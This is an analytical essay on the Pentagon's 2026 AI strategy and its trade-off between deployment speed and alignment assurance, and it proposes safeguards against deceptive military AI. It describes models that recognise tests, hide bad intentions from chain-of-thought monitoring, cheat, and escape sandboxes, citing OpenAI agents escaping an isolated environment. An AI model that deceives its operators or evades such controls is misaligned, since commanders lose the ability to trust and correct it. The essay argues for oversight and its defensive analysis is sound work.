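The Pentagon has considered this risk and decided to accept it. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, directs its leaders in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The Decoder reports that the Navy's later strategy makes the same trade-off.

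There is a serious argument for deploying military AI before assurance improves. An army that waits may fight in the meantime with worse intelligence and slower supply, and its soldiers will suffer for the delay. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who says that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink calls AI a race that the United States must not lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. Even CNAS, whose paper is about the dangers of misalignment, calls the urgency appropriate.

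An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a system would save ten soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would eliminate a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault. Sixty soldiers would die during the delay, so waiting would save lives on average only if the fault would kill more than 1,200 people. A fault in a supply robot could hardly kill that many, so the army should field the robot now and accept the risk. A fault in a system that interprets missile warnings could kill far more, so the army should wait. The strategy's sentence is probably right about many systems and wrong about a few, but it applies to all of them alike.

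The 30-day rule is harder to defend. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in model quality matters little, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. If so, a delay of another month or two to test a new model would also matter little. Too little testing may also slow adoption, because officers will not use a system they do not trust. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that militaries want weapons that work, and that doubts about validating AI in critical systems are a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

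The strategy measures success mostly by how fast systems are deployed and how much people use them. It also requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning truthful answers to users. The department intended these benchmarks to counter ideological bias, but they could be extended to test whether a model reports truthfully on its own work.

Senator Richard Blumenthal says that an AI system that escapes control and breaks into other systems endangers the Pentagon as much as anyone else. He told reporters that the department can be very good at assessing risks but has so far avoided assessing this one, according to Népszava.

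### Better tests and independent testers

CNAS wants the government to test for alignment separately from general reliability, in realistic copies of military networks that a model would find hard to recognise as tests. The worked example strongly supports testing in such copies. CNAS also warns buyers not to penalise a model whenever its chain of thought reveals bad intentions. Suppliers might then train the model to stop writing them down, and testers would lose one of their few direct signs of trouble.

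Another kind of exercise avoids the recognition problem. CNAS proposes that people play a misaligned model, with the same access to email and files that the real one would have, and try to do harm without being caught. If the safeguards miss the human attackers, they would probably miss a deceptive model too. The army learns how much damage the actual model could do if it were deceptive, but not whether it is deceptive. The four-step argument depends on the amount of possible damage.

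Independent evaluators would help because suppliers have an interest in good results and different testers notice different flaws. The main obstacle is a shortage of people. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Kane and Chaudhry (2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*) argue that the capacity to evaluate models lags behind the 30-day rule. However, Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and a board that waives only non-statutory rules cannot set that requirement aside.

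Practitioners are not confident either. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on advanced AI of 111 national security specialists, most with government experience. Twenty-six per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they predate the public disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face in the second half of July.

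### Several suppliers

An army that uses one model everywhere has a single point of failure. CNAS suggests buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another's work. The Pentagon has moved in this direction. Kane and Chaudhry report that its most classified networks now have eight suppliers, up from one.

How much this helps depends on whether the models fail independently. If two checking models each miss one false report in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one false report in 100 gets past both. If they have the same blind spots, about one in ten still does. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and AISI found some cheating in every model it checked, so full independence is unlikely. Using eight suppliers also gives no protection if each handles a different job and none checks another.

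### Insider rules and human handlers

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the conditions of its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and revoking its access if it does anything on an agreed list of disqualifying acts. Existing American rules on insiders mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. The recommendation is based on analogy and on laboratory behaviour, which they caution may not carry over to real use. It is still sensible, because monitoring and revocable access are useful whether the insider is malicious, mistaken or under an enemy's control.

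Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI systems think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind or predict everything it will do, but a trained handler can work with it effectively and remains responsible for what it does. This would narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap, since a particular person would answer for each system.

The proposal is a conceptual argument, and Wood does not report a trial of it. Its weak point is that a handler learns to judge an animal by working with it for a long time, whereas under the 30-day rule the model could change every few months, and the new one might behave differently. Handlers could also come to trust a familiar model too much if it has learned which reports please them. They would need regular exercises with known false reports, for the same reason that operators who approve targets do. Daniels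 similarly recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training, so that service members' confidence in it is "earned".

### Limits on what the machine may do

The most dependable response to deception is to restrict what a machine can do, because a restriction can work even if nobody detects it. For example, a language model that schedules supply runs might have no means of silencing a robot's alarm, and one that recommends targets might have no connection to the weapon. A separate limiter on the vehicle, like the one that keeps a robot inside its zone, does not depend on the model's honesty.

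Such limits have to be outside the model's reach. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July, so a capable model may get around a restriction that exists only in software it can attack. Limits also protect less against a model's advice than against its actions. If a model recommends a retreat for false reasons, the commander gives the order herself and no limit is broken. Before she does anything irreversible on such advice, she can require a second source that did not pass through the model. This takes time, so she has to reserve it for the decisions that could do the most harm.

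Limits also reduce a system's value, and CNAS expects pressure to relax them as models improve. An intelligence model is more useful with access to more data, and a planning model if it can send orders directly. Each extension will seem reasonable after another six months without an incident, but a commander who grants it for that reason is relying on the model's record alone. She would do better to decide beforehand what else she needs to see, such as a successful exercise against human attackers or a month of reports that match data from independent sensors.
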